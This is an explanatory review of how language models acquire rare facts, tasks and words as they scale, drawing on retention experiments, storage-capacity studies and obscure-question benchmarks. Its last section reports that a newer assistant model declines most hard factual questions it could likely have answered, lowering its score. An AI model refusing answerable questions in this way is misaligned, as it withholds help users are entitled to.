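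An experiment could distinguish Liu and Gore's proposal from the ranked-list account. In the ranked-list account, the exponent depends on how quickly importance falls with rank, so training on text with a different distribution of rare and common content should change the slope of the loss curve. Liu and Gore predict that, for a wide range of distributions, only the curve's height would change. Fits to existing model families are a poor test because those models learned from broadly similar mixtures of text.

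### Why the total is not enough

Even a perfectly measured loss curve can't show whether a network drops rare features or represents all features with some overlap, because both can produce the same curve. If feature frequencies fall as 1/rank², a network that drops its rare features has a loss proportional to 1/m, where m is its width. The loss of a network that represents every feature with some overlap is also proportional to 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss in both networks, although the first gains m new features and the second gains none because it already represents them all.

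Average loss can also hide which features improved. If a larger model gained one set of rare features and lost another of slightly lower importance, its average loss would still fall a little. It would also fall if the model stored the common features more cleanly and the rare ones no better. Liu and colleagues make the related point that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in abilities such as reasoning.

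Individual rare features are too small to detect in loss measurements. The fit with separate terms for width and depth was off by 0.4% on average, or about 0.014 bits per token for a model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token. The village feature described earlier lowers the loss by only 0.00000003 bits per token, so a model could gain or lose nearly half a million features of that size without changing its loss by more than the fit's average error.

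## Pretraining experiments with rare tasks added at known frequencies

Average loss is too coarse to show whether a model has learned one rare skill, but an experimenter can add an artificial skill to the training text and test for it separately. Natural skills are hard to study this way because a task such as comparing two numbers takes so many forms in ordinary text that nobody can count how often it appears. With an invented task, the experimenter sets the frequency, and can vary either model size or task frequency while holding the other fixed to isolate its effect. Huang and colleagues did this with small regression networks and then with language models, and their results are the main evidence for the retention account.

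### How common tasks push out a rare feature

The regression networks are the linear ones described earlier, in which the best encoder of width m keeps the m features with the highest utility. To explain how training arrives there, Huang and colleagues analyse the updates that the common tasks produce. Let δ be the total utility of the common features that the encoder has not captured, and u₁ the utility of the most useful common feature. The size of the common tasks' combined gradient is then at most

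2√(u₁δ)

As a network learns the common tasks, δ and this limit both shrink. A wide network can bring δ close to zero, and the common tasks then hardly disturb the rest of the encoder.

Once a network of any width has converged to the best features for the common tasks, the gradient from those tasks averages zero, however much of them remains unlearned. The formula therefore doesn't show that this gradient stays large in a narrow network. Width matters when a rare-task batch tilts one of the encoder's directions away from a common feature and towards a rare one. Training on the common tasks then moves the direction back, unless the rare feature has a higher utility than the weakest common feature the network represents.

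In the earlier example with two tasks, the first feature of the rare task had a utility of 0.150. A network of width 2 holds two common features, and the rare feature can't displace the weaker one, which has a utility of 0.213. At width 3, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.094, so the rare feature replaces it. The ranked list also adds the rare feature at width 3. In these networks, the retention account describes how gradient descent produces the ranking, and the two accounts predict the same final network.

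Huang and colleagues illustrate the pull with a single neuron. The common task depends on a direction a and the rare task on a perpendicular direction b. The neuron's own direction is

u = cos θ · a + sin θ · b

so at θ = 0 it serves only the common task. The loss is sin²θ on the common task and cos²θ on the rare one. The derivative of sin²θ is sin 2θ, so a common step with learning rate η changes θ to θ − η sin 2θ, and a rare step changes it to θ + η sin 2θ. When θ is small, sin 2θ is about 2θ, and each common step multiplies θ by 1 − 2η. After a gap of G common steps, what remains of an initial angle θ₀ is

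θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G θ₀ ≈ e^(−2ηG) θ₀

At η = 0.01, half of the rare task's alignment remains after 35 common steps, 14% after 100, and less than 0.01% after 500.

This decay alone does not make long gaps worse if the rare task's overall frequency stays the same. When η is small, each common step multiplies tan θ by about e^(−2η) and each rare step multiplies it by about e^(2η), regardless of order. So one rare step in every ten has the same long-run effect as ten consecutive rare steps in every hundred, and in both cases the neuron ends up serving the more frequent task. If spacing matters at a fixed frequency, the cause must be something the example leaves out.

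Huang and colleagues tested whether the gap between exposures to the rare task matters by withholding the task for G steps and then putting all the missed examples into one batch. The rare task made up about 0.06% of the examples in every run, while G ranged from 64 to 1,280 and network width from 32 to 256. Longer gaps left less of the rare task in the encoder at the end of training, and the drop was much steeper in narrow networks. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each of these batches but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to it.

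Part of this follows from the ranked list. If task frequencies fall as 1/k² and the variances within a task as 1/j², which appears to match these runs, the first feature of the rarest of the 32 tasks ranks about 115th. Networks of width 32 and 96 would then leave it out whatever the gap, so only the wider ones test retention separately. The optimiser may also contribute. Huang and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, and capped the size of each gradient. Both limit how far one batch can move a network, so a network may learn less from a batch packed with rare examples than from the same examples spread out, even if it forgets nothing. It is less clear why that would hurt narrow networks more.

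### Two invented tasks in OLMo models

For the language-model experiment, Huang and colleagues trained five sizes of OLMo, a model family with public code and training data, on up to 210 billion tokens. The models have more parameters than their names indicate. The last column of the table assumes training on the full 210 billion tokens.

| Name | Parameters | Width | Layers | Tokens per parameter |
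|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 8 | 30,000 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 192 | 16 | 7,300 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 16 | 565 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 16 | 164 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 16 | 45 |

Each example of an invented task consists of three tokens placed at the start of a training sequence. The first two come from a set of 100 ordinary tokens, each of which stands for a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the third token is one of two labels that show whether the first number is smaller than the second. For instance, "pony" in "address analyze pony" means that the first number is smaller. In the modular-addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The experiments use half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model can do well on the test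 pairs only by learning something about the hidden numbers.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which Huang and colleagues describe as roughly a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches. The highest frequency is hard to reconcile with the batch size, since a thousand three-token examples would make up only about 0.003 of the tokens in a modular-addition batch. The lower frequencies are consistent with examples per token. For the comparison task, with about 4.2 million tokens per batch and 50,000 batches, they give the following counts.

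| Frequency | Examples per batch | Average appearances of each training pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 100 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1 |

The hypothetical village, at one token in a hundred million, is rarer than any of these.

### Loss and held-out accuracy

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, as measured by both training loss and accuracy on the test pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies showed *grokking*, in which a model begins to solve unseen cases long after it has memorised its training examples. Each model learned tasks in order of frequency, including two natural tasks from the ordinary training text, one of which was adding two numbers below 100.

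Because larger models also learn faster, Huang and colleagues compared models at equal loss on ordinary text. At frequencies from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, all sizes followed roughly the same curve. Small and large models with the same loss on ordinary text were about equally good at the comparison task, so larger size only made learning faster. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models departed from the shared curve one after another, and their task losses levelled off at different values. The larger models also had lower task loss at this frequency for the same amount of computation.

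This is probably the paper's most informative result. Slow learning alone would not make the small models deviate from a curve that tracks general progress, and differences in total exposure can't explain the deviation because exposure was the same for every model size.

To test the effect of spacing, Huang and colleagues injected N comparison examples every N batches, for N = 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Losses were almost identical for short gaps but higher for long ones, although every model saw the task equally often. As in the regression networks, the optimiser's limit on any single update could explain some of this effect. In separate runs with 100 examples every 100 batches, the loss on the task fell further in larger models.

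### Task features inside the models

A model that has inferred the hidden numbers should represent them. Huang and colleagues looked for the comparison feature with distributed alignment search, which uses training to find directions that have a specified causal effect. In a model that had learned the task, they found one direction in the first layer that encodes the order of the 100 tokens. Replacing a token's position along that direction with another token's position changed the model's answer as predicted 96% of the time. The model therefore uses the direction to make its prediction, which an ordinary probe could not have shown.

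They then measured how well a linear regression could read the token order from each model's hidden states, using the 50 directions along which those states vary most. For modular addition, they looked for Fourier modes, wave-like patterns in how the hidden state changes as the answer runs from 0 to 99. Earlier studies had found that networks use such patterns to add. A mode counted as present in a layer if it explained at least about 4% of the variance, twice what it would explain if all modes contributed equally.

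Both kinds of feature appeared more clearly in larger models and at higher frequencies, and their presence was closely associated with test accuracy. However, the count of Fourier modes is summed over all layers, which puts the smallest model at a disadvantage because it has half as many layers. A weak reading from a small model is also ambiguous, since the feature could be missing, noisy or temporarily erased.

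### Gradient similarity

Huang and colleagues tested the retention account's more specific claim about training updates. They took the first-layer neurons with the largest task gradients and computed the direction in which all 10,000 comparison examples together would change them. They then measured the cosine similarity between this task direction and the gradient from each training batch, and between the task direction and the part of that gradient due to ordinary text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is negative when they oppose each other.

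| Model | Whole batch, when it contained the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | Fluctuated widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, the batch gradient pointed slightly along the task direction when the batch contained the task, while gradients from ordinary text had almost no component in that direction. In the 20M model, ordinary text produced similarities as large as those from the task. Huang and colleagues attribute this to random collisions and interpret it as interference.

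The 20M figure is positive, which fits poorly with this interpretation. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so a positive similarity means that the update from ordinary text would lower the loss on the task. Overwriting requires a negative similarity. The wide range suggests that the effect is unstable and may sometimes be harmful, but an average of 0.10 does not show that ordinary text undoes what the model learned.

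Some of the difference between sizes would arise for any two unrelated directions, because the typical similarity of random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d. A first-layer neuron in the 1B model has about 11 times as many input weights as one in the 20M model, so random similarities should be about 3.3 times smaller if the same number of neurons is compared. The ranges in the table differ by a factor of 4.5. This is consistent with wide models having more room for unrelated updates, but it provides little evidence about rare tasks in particular.

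### Limits of the design

Every model used the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, although developers usually choose higher rates for smaller models. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because a higher rate would let a small model learn more from each rare example but, according to the one-neuron formula, would also make it forget faster between examples.

The smallest model is a weak point of comparison because it has half as many layers as the others, which differ from each other mainly in width. Its input and output tables, which cover a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, also take up about 6.4 million of its 7 million parameters, leaving around half a million for all eight layers.

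The experiments used only two artificial tasks, and neither has much in common with ordinary text. This makes their frequency easy to control, but it also means that common features can't help a model learn the tasks, as they can with a rare subject such as the village. Nothing else in the corpus would help a model learn that "address" stands for a smaller number than "analyze". The experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly small models handle natural rare content.

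Huang and colleagues say that they did not test larger language models or over-trained ones, and that very different frequencies might give different results. However, their first table suggests that the smallest model was over-trained, because it would have seen 1,500 times the 20 tokens per parameter usual in compute-optimal training. The 4B model saw only about twice that ratio. They also don't claim to explain scaling completely. They regard limits on what a network can express and differences in how efficiently it uses data as complementary explanations, and they explicitly deny that a model can learn a rare task only by being larger.

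### Thresholds when facts compete with web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a similar pattern with invented facts. They generated biographies of fictional people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them with web text. They trained Pythia models on the mixture and tested whether each model could complete sentences about these people.

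When the training data included 320,000 biographies at a fixed share of the text, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain model size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. There was also a threshold in the share of biographical text: in 32-billion-token runs, a 70-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 25% and began to improve steadily only above 30%.

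Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the training mixture, Gu and colleagues extended the run to 512 billion tokens. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. At shares above 30%, accuracy started rising after a few hundred appearances. The biographies' share of the mixture therefore mattered much more than how many times the model saw each one.

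They explain this as allocation of a limited number of bits in the weights. Suppose a fact comes up with frequency f. Storing one more bit about it lowers the average loss by f. If the loss on web text is C + A/M^α for a model that can store M bits, using that bit for web text instead lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). The fact is worth storing only if f is larger, so the threshold frequency is

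f* ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

This is the same ranked list, but with bits of storage instead of directions. The transition is abrupt because all the biographies are equally frequent, so they reach the threshold together. Gu and colleagues expect a less abrupt change in natural collections, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty.

A further experiment varied the frequency across 100 groups of biographies to find the rarest group that each model could still learn. The lowest learnable frequency fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 1.15, reasonably close to the 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts that were about 14 times as rare.

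The theory describes the best possible use of a given capacity and does not account for forgetting during training. However, raising the share of biographies also shortens the gap before each one reappears, so the thresholds are also consistent with the retention account. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the gaps while keeping the share constant, as in the matched-frequency runs on OLMo.

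### Forgetting and spare capacity

How much a model forgets may depend on how much of its capacity is already in use. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million parameters on either 20 or 17,000 tokens per parameter, then trained them further on Spanish. To prevent forgetting, they used a form of *replay*, penalising any change in a model's predictions on text it had generated before the Spanish training. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English.

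Among models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting far more than size did. Much of the forgetting in small models was therefore due to a lack of replay rather than limited capacity. Replay stopped being enough only when a model was nearly saturated.

This is relevant to the OLMo runs because ordinary pretraining constantly repeats common content but seldom repeats rare content. The smallest OLMo models were also trained on about as many tokens per parameter as Marek and colleagues' saturated model, so some of their failure on rare tasks may be due to saturation, which better spacing would not fix. The comparison is loose because Marek and colleagues mostly trained models with at most 46 million parameters and studied forgetting after pretraining, usually with a single new task.

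Larger models sometimes forget more. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites studies of continual fine-tuning in which forgetting became more severe as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. One possible reason is that larger models have learned more to begin with and so have more to forget. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss would reduce this initial difference.

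Early training can also make later material harder to learn. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures and then on a real task. Narrow networks did much worse on the real task than networks of the same width that had started with it, so they had enough capacity for the task but did not learn it. In wide networks, the order made almost no difference.

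In language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, training first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish raised the final loss on English. This part of the evidence is weaker because the comparison models trained on English throughout and so saw about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng then used English text from the later stage for a random 30% of all updates. This closed part of the gap without adding parameters or new data.

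### Raising frequency instead of adding parameters

When the comparison task was more frequent, the small OLMo models kept pace with the large ones at the same general loss. Their failure when the task was rare therefore can't be mainly because no setting of their parameters performs it, since that limit would apply at every frequency. Modular addition is less clear, because the smaller models did not generalise on it even at the higher frequencies.

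A model may also be able to perform the rare task but lack the capacity to perform it alongside more useful ones, as in the linear networks and the theory of Gu and colleagues. Or it may have enough capacity for all of them but forget the rare task between occurrences, which is the strict form of the retention account. One could test this directly by starting a small model from parameters that already perform both the rare and the more useful tasks, then continuing training on the ordinary mixture. Lack of capacity would be the likelier cause if the rare skill faded even when its examples were evenly spaced, whereas poor retention would be likelier if it faded only when there were long gaps between them.

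Raising the frequency of a task helps in either case, because it increases the task's importance and shortens the gaps between its occurrences. In the one-neuron example with η = 0.01, halving a gap of 100 steps raises the surviving alignment from 14% to 37%. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency could be a more efficient way to teach it than training a larger model. Based on the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, making a fact ten times as frequent helps the model learn it about as much as making the model seven times as large.

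Unlike adding parameters, making a task more frequent takes capacity from other tasks. In the two-task linear network of width 2, raising the rare task's share of the examples from 15% to 21% is enough for the network to represent that task's first feature, but this feature replaces the common task's second one.

| Change | Variance missed, common task | Variance missed, rare task |
|---|---|---|
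| None (width 2, rare task at 15%) | 24% | 100% |
| Raise the rare task to 21% | 39% | 39% |
| Widen the network to 3 | 24% | 39% |

Gu and colleagues found the same drawback in language models. In a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, raising the share of biographical text to 30% lowered average accuracy on general tests by about two percentage points, and the model still recalled almost none of the biographies. Keeping the share lower and discarding some of the biographies worked better, because each remaining one then appeared more often. When a random quarter of the biographies were kept, the model recalled 23.5% of the facts in the full set, which was nearly everything it had been shown. When 56% were kept, it recalled 39.8%, but when 62.5% were kept, it recalled almost none.

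Restating facts in fewer words can make them more frequent without discarding any. Gu and colleagues supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with short entries giving only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%. When the added entries came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Such methods can raise the frequency of a chosen set of facts, but not of all rare content at once, because the frequencies in a training mixture add up to one.

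## Rare facts and words: how recall changes with model size

The simplest way to find out whether a small model lacks rare knowledge is to ask it something obscure, such as which river runs through a little-known village. Anyone can do this with a released model, so recall data covers models hundreds of times larger than those in the controlled experiments. But recall data describes a model's behaviour, and is only weak evidence of what the model represents internally.

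A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the village feature. It may never have stored the river's name, or it may have stored the name but given another one a higher probability.

A correct answer isn't good evidence of a dedicated direction either. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained a model with width 1,024 and about 250 million parameters on invented biographies of ten million people. It stored about two bits of biography per parameter. A separate vector of 1,024 numbers for each person would have required about ten billion numbers, forty times the model's parameter count. The model must therefore build its representation of each person from parts that many people share, such as first names and surnames.

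### Bits per parameter

The biographies give the same five kinds of fact as those of Gu and colleagues, plus a pronoun, all chosen at random. Nothing else in the text helps to predict them, so they contain exactly 47.6 bits of information per person, plus a few for the name. For example, the birth city is one of 200, which takes 7.6 bits to specify. If a trained model gives the right city a probability of ½, its loss on the city is one bit, and Allen-Zhu and Li count the other 6.6 bits as stored. They ignore the loss on the words around the facts.

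The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters and were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people, with each fact appearing 1,000 times in varied wording. The best models at each dataset size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference beyond their effect on the parameter count, and removing the neuron layers also made little difference. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each lost almost none of the stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits lost more than half. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

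Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026; a different Li from Allen-Zhu's co-author). Morris and colleagues were measuring memorisation, which they separated from generalisation. Memorised information can include the exact wording of a text, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't count. Facts and wording compete for the same weights. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each biography a single fixed wording, the models stored slightly fewer facts, probably because they used some of their capacity to store the sentences.

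The table below gives the figures for a model with a billion parameters. The first two rows are extrapolations to twice the largest model size that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

| What the figure measures | Bits per parameter | Total for 1 billion parameters | Equivalent in invented biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 megabytes | about 40 million people |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 megabytes | about 20 million people |
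| Memorised training data | 3.6 | 450 megabytes | not comparable |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, few enough to fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. Real models of that size still miss many facts in Wikipedia, so the number of bits they can store is probably not their only limit.

A model may also store a fact but be unable to recall it when asked. Models trained on one fixed wording of each biography could complete the original sentences but answered almost no questions about the same people, even after training on questions about other people. A model's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that its weights don't contain the fact.

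### Exposure and competing text

A rare fact can easily appear fewer than 1,000 times. Suppose the village comes up once in a hundred million tokens and one mention in a hundred names the river. A trillion training tokens would then contain 10,000 mentions of the village, but only 100 of them would name the river.

The 1-bit figure would still be optimistic, because the model in that experiment had nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with other text. One-eighth of the training text described the people the models were tested on, who still appeared 100 times each. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The models learned almost nothing about the people from the pool, yet they stored up to 20 times less about the people they were tested on. The amount stored fell by a factor of 3 when each tested fact appeared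 300 times and by a factor of 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times, both compared with 100 appearances in undiluted text.

When the other seven-eighths of the text described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models lost nothing, presumably because they soon learned the repeated text and its gradients became small, as Huang and colleagues would predict. The harm came from text that stays unpredictable, which keeps producing large gradients. Running out of storage is an unlikely explanation, because the models stored so little of the unpredictable text.

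Putting a special token at the start of each useful biography cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold. A model of the same size could therefore store far more of the rare facts once it could easily tell useful text from junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding a website's name to its pages would have the same effect in real pretraining. They report only peak capacities for these runs, so it is unclear whether dilution reduces capacity more in small models than in large ones.

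### Obscure questions across 93 models

Two early studies shaped later work on real facts. According to Li, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on rare facts rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size in the BLOOM family. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that looking up a text worked where the model's own memory failed. Both studies used models now several generations old.

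Li's own test is much more recent and covers a far wider range. It has 1,400 questions on subjects such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and 1,311 of them remained after a check for ambiguous names. Li tested 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score, and size explained 91% of the variance.

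Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models. A question belongs to tier 4, for instance, if the tier-4 reference model answered it correctly and the tier-3 model didn't.

| Tier | Reference model that answers | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 |
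| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 8 |
| 7 | None of them | 2 |

Increasing model size helps most on questions of medium difficulty. It has little effect on the easiest questions, which nearly every model can answer, or on the hardest, which almost none can. It looks as if each model can recall facts up to some level of difficulty, and that level rises with model size.

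However, the procedure itself produces some of that pattern. Sorting questions by which model answers them guarantees that the reference models, at least, will progress through the tiers in order. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that their answers were probably ambiguous. Some surely were, but a fact that a small model has and a larger one lacks would count against the ranked-list account. The reference models come from three developers with different training data, so some of the dropped questions should be genuine cases of this. The remaining questions can't be used to measure how often the larger model's knowledge includes the smaller one's.

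The straight line against log size is weak evidence too. Suppose there are a billion facts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and a model with ten times the parameters recalls facts ten times further down the list, ranked from most to least frequent. If questions sample facts in proportion to their frequency, each tenfold increase in size adds about 11 percentage points to accuracy, because each tenfold range of ranks contains about the same share of all mentions. A test with equal numbers of questions at each level of obscurity would also give a roughly straight line, whether the gain within each level was sudden or gradual.

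### Cutoff or gradual gain

Marking answers right or wrong makes learning look more sudden than it is. Li notes that a founding year is typically one of about 500 plausible years, or roughly 9 bits of information. A model that has stored some of those bits can narrow the range but can't give the year. The table assumes that there are 512 possible years and that the model guesses evenly among those it hasn't ruled out.

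| Bits stored | Years still possible | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 64 | 2% |
| 6 | 8 | 13% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 100% |

A model with two-thirds of the information needed for an exact answer would get it wrong seven times out of eight. If larger models stored every fact slightly more precisely, as the interference account suggests, a test of exact answers would still show facts appearing one after another as model size increased, with the common ones first.

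The opposite mistake is also possible, because a tier's average will rise smoothly if each fact has a sharp cutoff but the facts within the tier differ in frequency. Tier-4 questions are those that a 32-billion-parameter model missed and a 235-billion-parameter model answered, yet a straight-line fit gives a gain of only 30 points per tenfold increase in model size. The fit understates the steepest part of the curve, but the rise is clearly spread over a wide range of sizes.

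The recall data supports a gradual cutoff over a wide range of obscurity, because the facts a larger model newly gets right are mostly the next most obscure ones. It doesn't show that smaller models store nothing about those facts. Settling that would require comparing the probability that models of different sizes, trained on the same text, give to each right answer.

Li's results give direct evidence that a model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored information about the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in Li's fit, answered 16.5% of tier-6 questions correctly when it replied directly and 46.4% when it first wrote out a chain of reasoning. The weights were the same both times, and reasoning can't create a founding year, though it can help a model rule out bad guesses, so many of these facts were at least partly present. This gain was extreme compared with the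 average of 2.3 points across the 30 models that Li tested both ways, some of which scored lower with reasoning.

Li also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that popular knowledge tends to suppress less popular knowledge in a model's answers. This sounds more like interference than missing knowledge, although a model with no information about an obscure subject might also fall back on a popular one.

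### Which facts count as rare

A subject's fame is a poor guide to whether models can answer a question about it. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding years, grouping subjects by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them.

| Wikipedia editions | Average share of models correct, name | Average share of models correct, year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
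| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

A larger share of models know the name for the best-known subjects than for the middle group, but the share that know the year is no larger. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention the year it opened. Li concludes that each fact must itself appear often enough for a model to learn it. If so, importance is a property of the link between the bridge and the year, and a strong, frequently used bridge feature does little to strengthen that link.

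The founding years of towns and villages were the hardest group, with recall about 31 points below what their Wikipedia coverage would predict. A village's name appears in weather reports, sports results and timetables, which don't give its founding date. A model could have a good feature for the village and still fail this question, so a recall test can't replace a search for features.

Recognition also depends on a person's name. Among computer scientists with similar citation counts, models recognised 45% of those with distinctive names and 23% of those with common East Asian names. Several people with a common name may share the same few tokens, so a model has to use context to tell them apart. Crosstalk between the representations of similar people would produce this gap, but so would a scarcity of text that makes clear which person is meant.

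### Rare words at a fixed model size

Rare words are a different kind of test from rare facts, because a model can often work out how to use a rare word from its general knowledge of the language. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) paired words that were about equally common in a model's training text, had a large language model write a sentence for each, and then swapped the words. For example, sentences about a sleeping cat and a sailing boat become sentences about a sleeping boat and a sailing cat. A model passes if it gives the original sentences a higher probability than the altered ones. Other parts of the benchmark use the same method to test grammar.

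One study tested eight model designs of around 150 million parameters, training one version of each on 10 million words and another on 100 million. Accuracy fell steadily as words became rarer, by about 21 points for the versions trained on 10 million words and 16 points for those trained on 100 million. The designs also differed much more on rare words than on common ones, so parameter count is not the only factor in how well a model handles rare words.

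More training text helped even with words that appeared the same number of times. A word that occurred eight times in 100 million words was generally easier for the models than one that occurred eight times in 10 million, although its occurrences were ten times further apart. If forgetting between occurrences were the main problem, the longer gaps should have made the word harder. A model trained on more text probably represents the rest of the sentence better and so learns more from each occurrence. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of test words differ and the models may have made different numbers of passes over their data.

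In the OLMo experiments, the surrounding text provided no such help with the invented tasks. Rare words seem to depend heavily on common features, so small models may handle them better than isolated facts. Algayres and colleagues didn't vary model size, so their results can't show how much a larger model would have gained.

Giving the models relevant text along with the test sentence improved word-meaning scores for nearly all of them without further training, but did not improve grammar scores. The models could therefore use information about word meaning that they had not retained.

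### Languages with little text

Languages with little text online are a larger-scale case of rare content. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated 100 school math problem templates into 15 languages and tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The results for the Qwen2.5 family are typical of how the gap between languages with more and less online text closes as models grow.

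| Parameters | Correct in English | Correct in Marathi |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% | 1.5% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 32% |
| 14 billion | 95% | 62% |
| 32 billion | 97% | 72% |
| 72 billion | 98% | 80% |

English accuracy has almost no room to improve beyond 7 billion parameters, so the shrinking gap overstates Marathi's progress relative to English. Using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, reduces this problem. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, log-odds rose by 1.2 in English and 2.2 in Marathi, so Marathi still gained more.

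Across all the models, Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that doubling the parameters adds 0.99 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and doubling the number of web pages in a language adds 0.25. Starting from 50% correct, the first change would raise accuracy to 73% and the second to 56%. They conclude that doubling model size has about the same effect as doubling the language data four times, or having 15 times as much text. The coefficients in their main table are about 0.95 and 0.27, which would reduce the equivalent increase in text to 11 times.

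Either ratio needs careful handling. The estimate comes from comparing languages, not from doubling the amount of Marathi in a training set. It uses the number of pages in a public web crawl as a stand-in for the text each model saw, and languages with more pages differ in other ways too. The task is also mathematics, which a model can learn mostly in English and then apply in Marathi, so the figures are weak evidence about facts that appear only in Marathi text. Some failures were in formatting rather than mathematics, since models put their answer in the requested format 94.5% of the time in German but 77.1% of the time in Marathi.

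Larger models were less sensitive to how much text a language had. Making a model about 3.6 times as large reduced the effect of language data by about a third. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only the models that scored below 90% in English, the reduction was closer to a fifth, so part of the original reduction came from English scores reaching their ceiling. The remaining reduction agrees with the recall results, in which size also matters most where data is scarce but not negligible.

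### Mixture-of-experts models

Parameter count and width usually grow together, but they don't have to in a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its layers has many groups of neurons, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Adding experts adds parameters that can store facts without widening the hidden state.

Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the neurons in each layer with 32 smaller experts. At a given width, this layer has about 5.7 times as many parameters as an ordinary one, but each token uses only half as many as it would in an ordinary layer. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, capacity per parameter fell by a factor of 1.3, so a mixture-of-experts model should hold over four times as many facts as an ordinary model of the same width and depth. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity per parameter fell by a factor of 1.5, so the model should still hold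 nearly four times as many.

Released models show a similar pattern. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's fit, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 41% for the number active for each token. This evidence is harder to interpret than Allen-Zhu and Li's because the models with the most experts also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways.

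This result is hard to reconcile with any explanation of fact recall that relies on width alone. The number of directions in a layer and the overlap between them depend on its width, and adding experts doesn't change that width. Models can evidently recall more facts without a wider hidden state, at least in this range. The toy models of superposition may still be right about features such as topics and languages, but the number of facts a model can recall is a poor test of those toy models.

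### Refusals and training data

After pretraining, developers train models further before release, partly to stop them from making things up, and this can outweigh the effect of size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier-5 questions, the older model declined to answer 15% of the time and the newer one 85%. The lower score is far more likely to come from the newer model declining questions it could have answered than from the 22-fold difference in parameters that a 21.5-point gap would correspond to on Li's scale.

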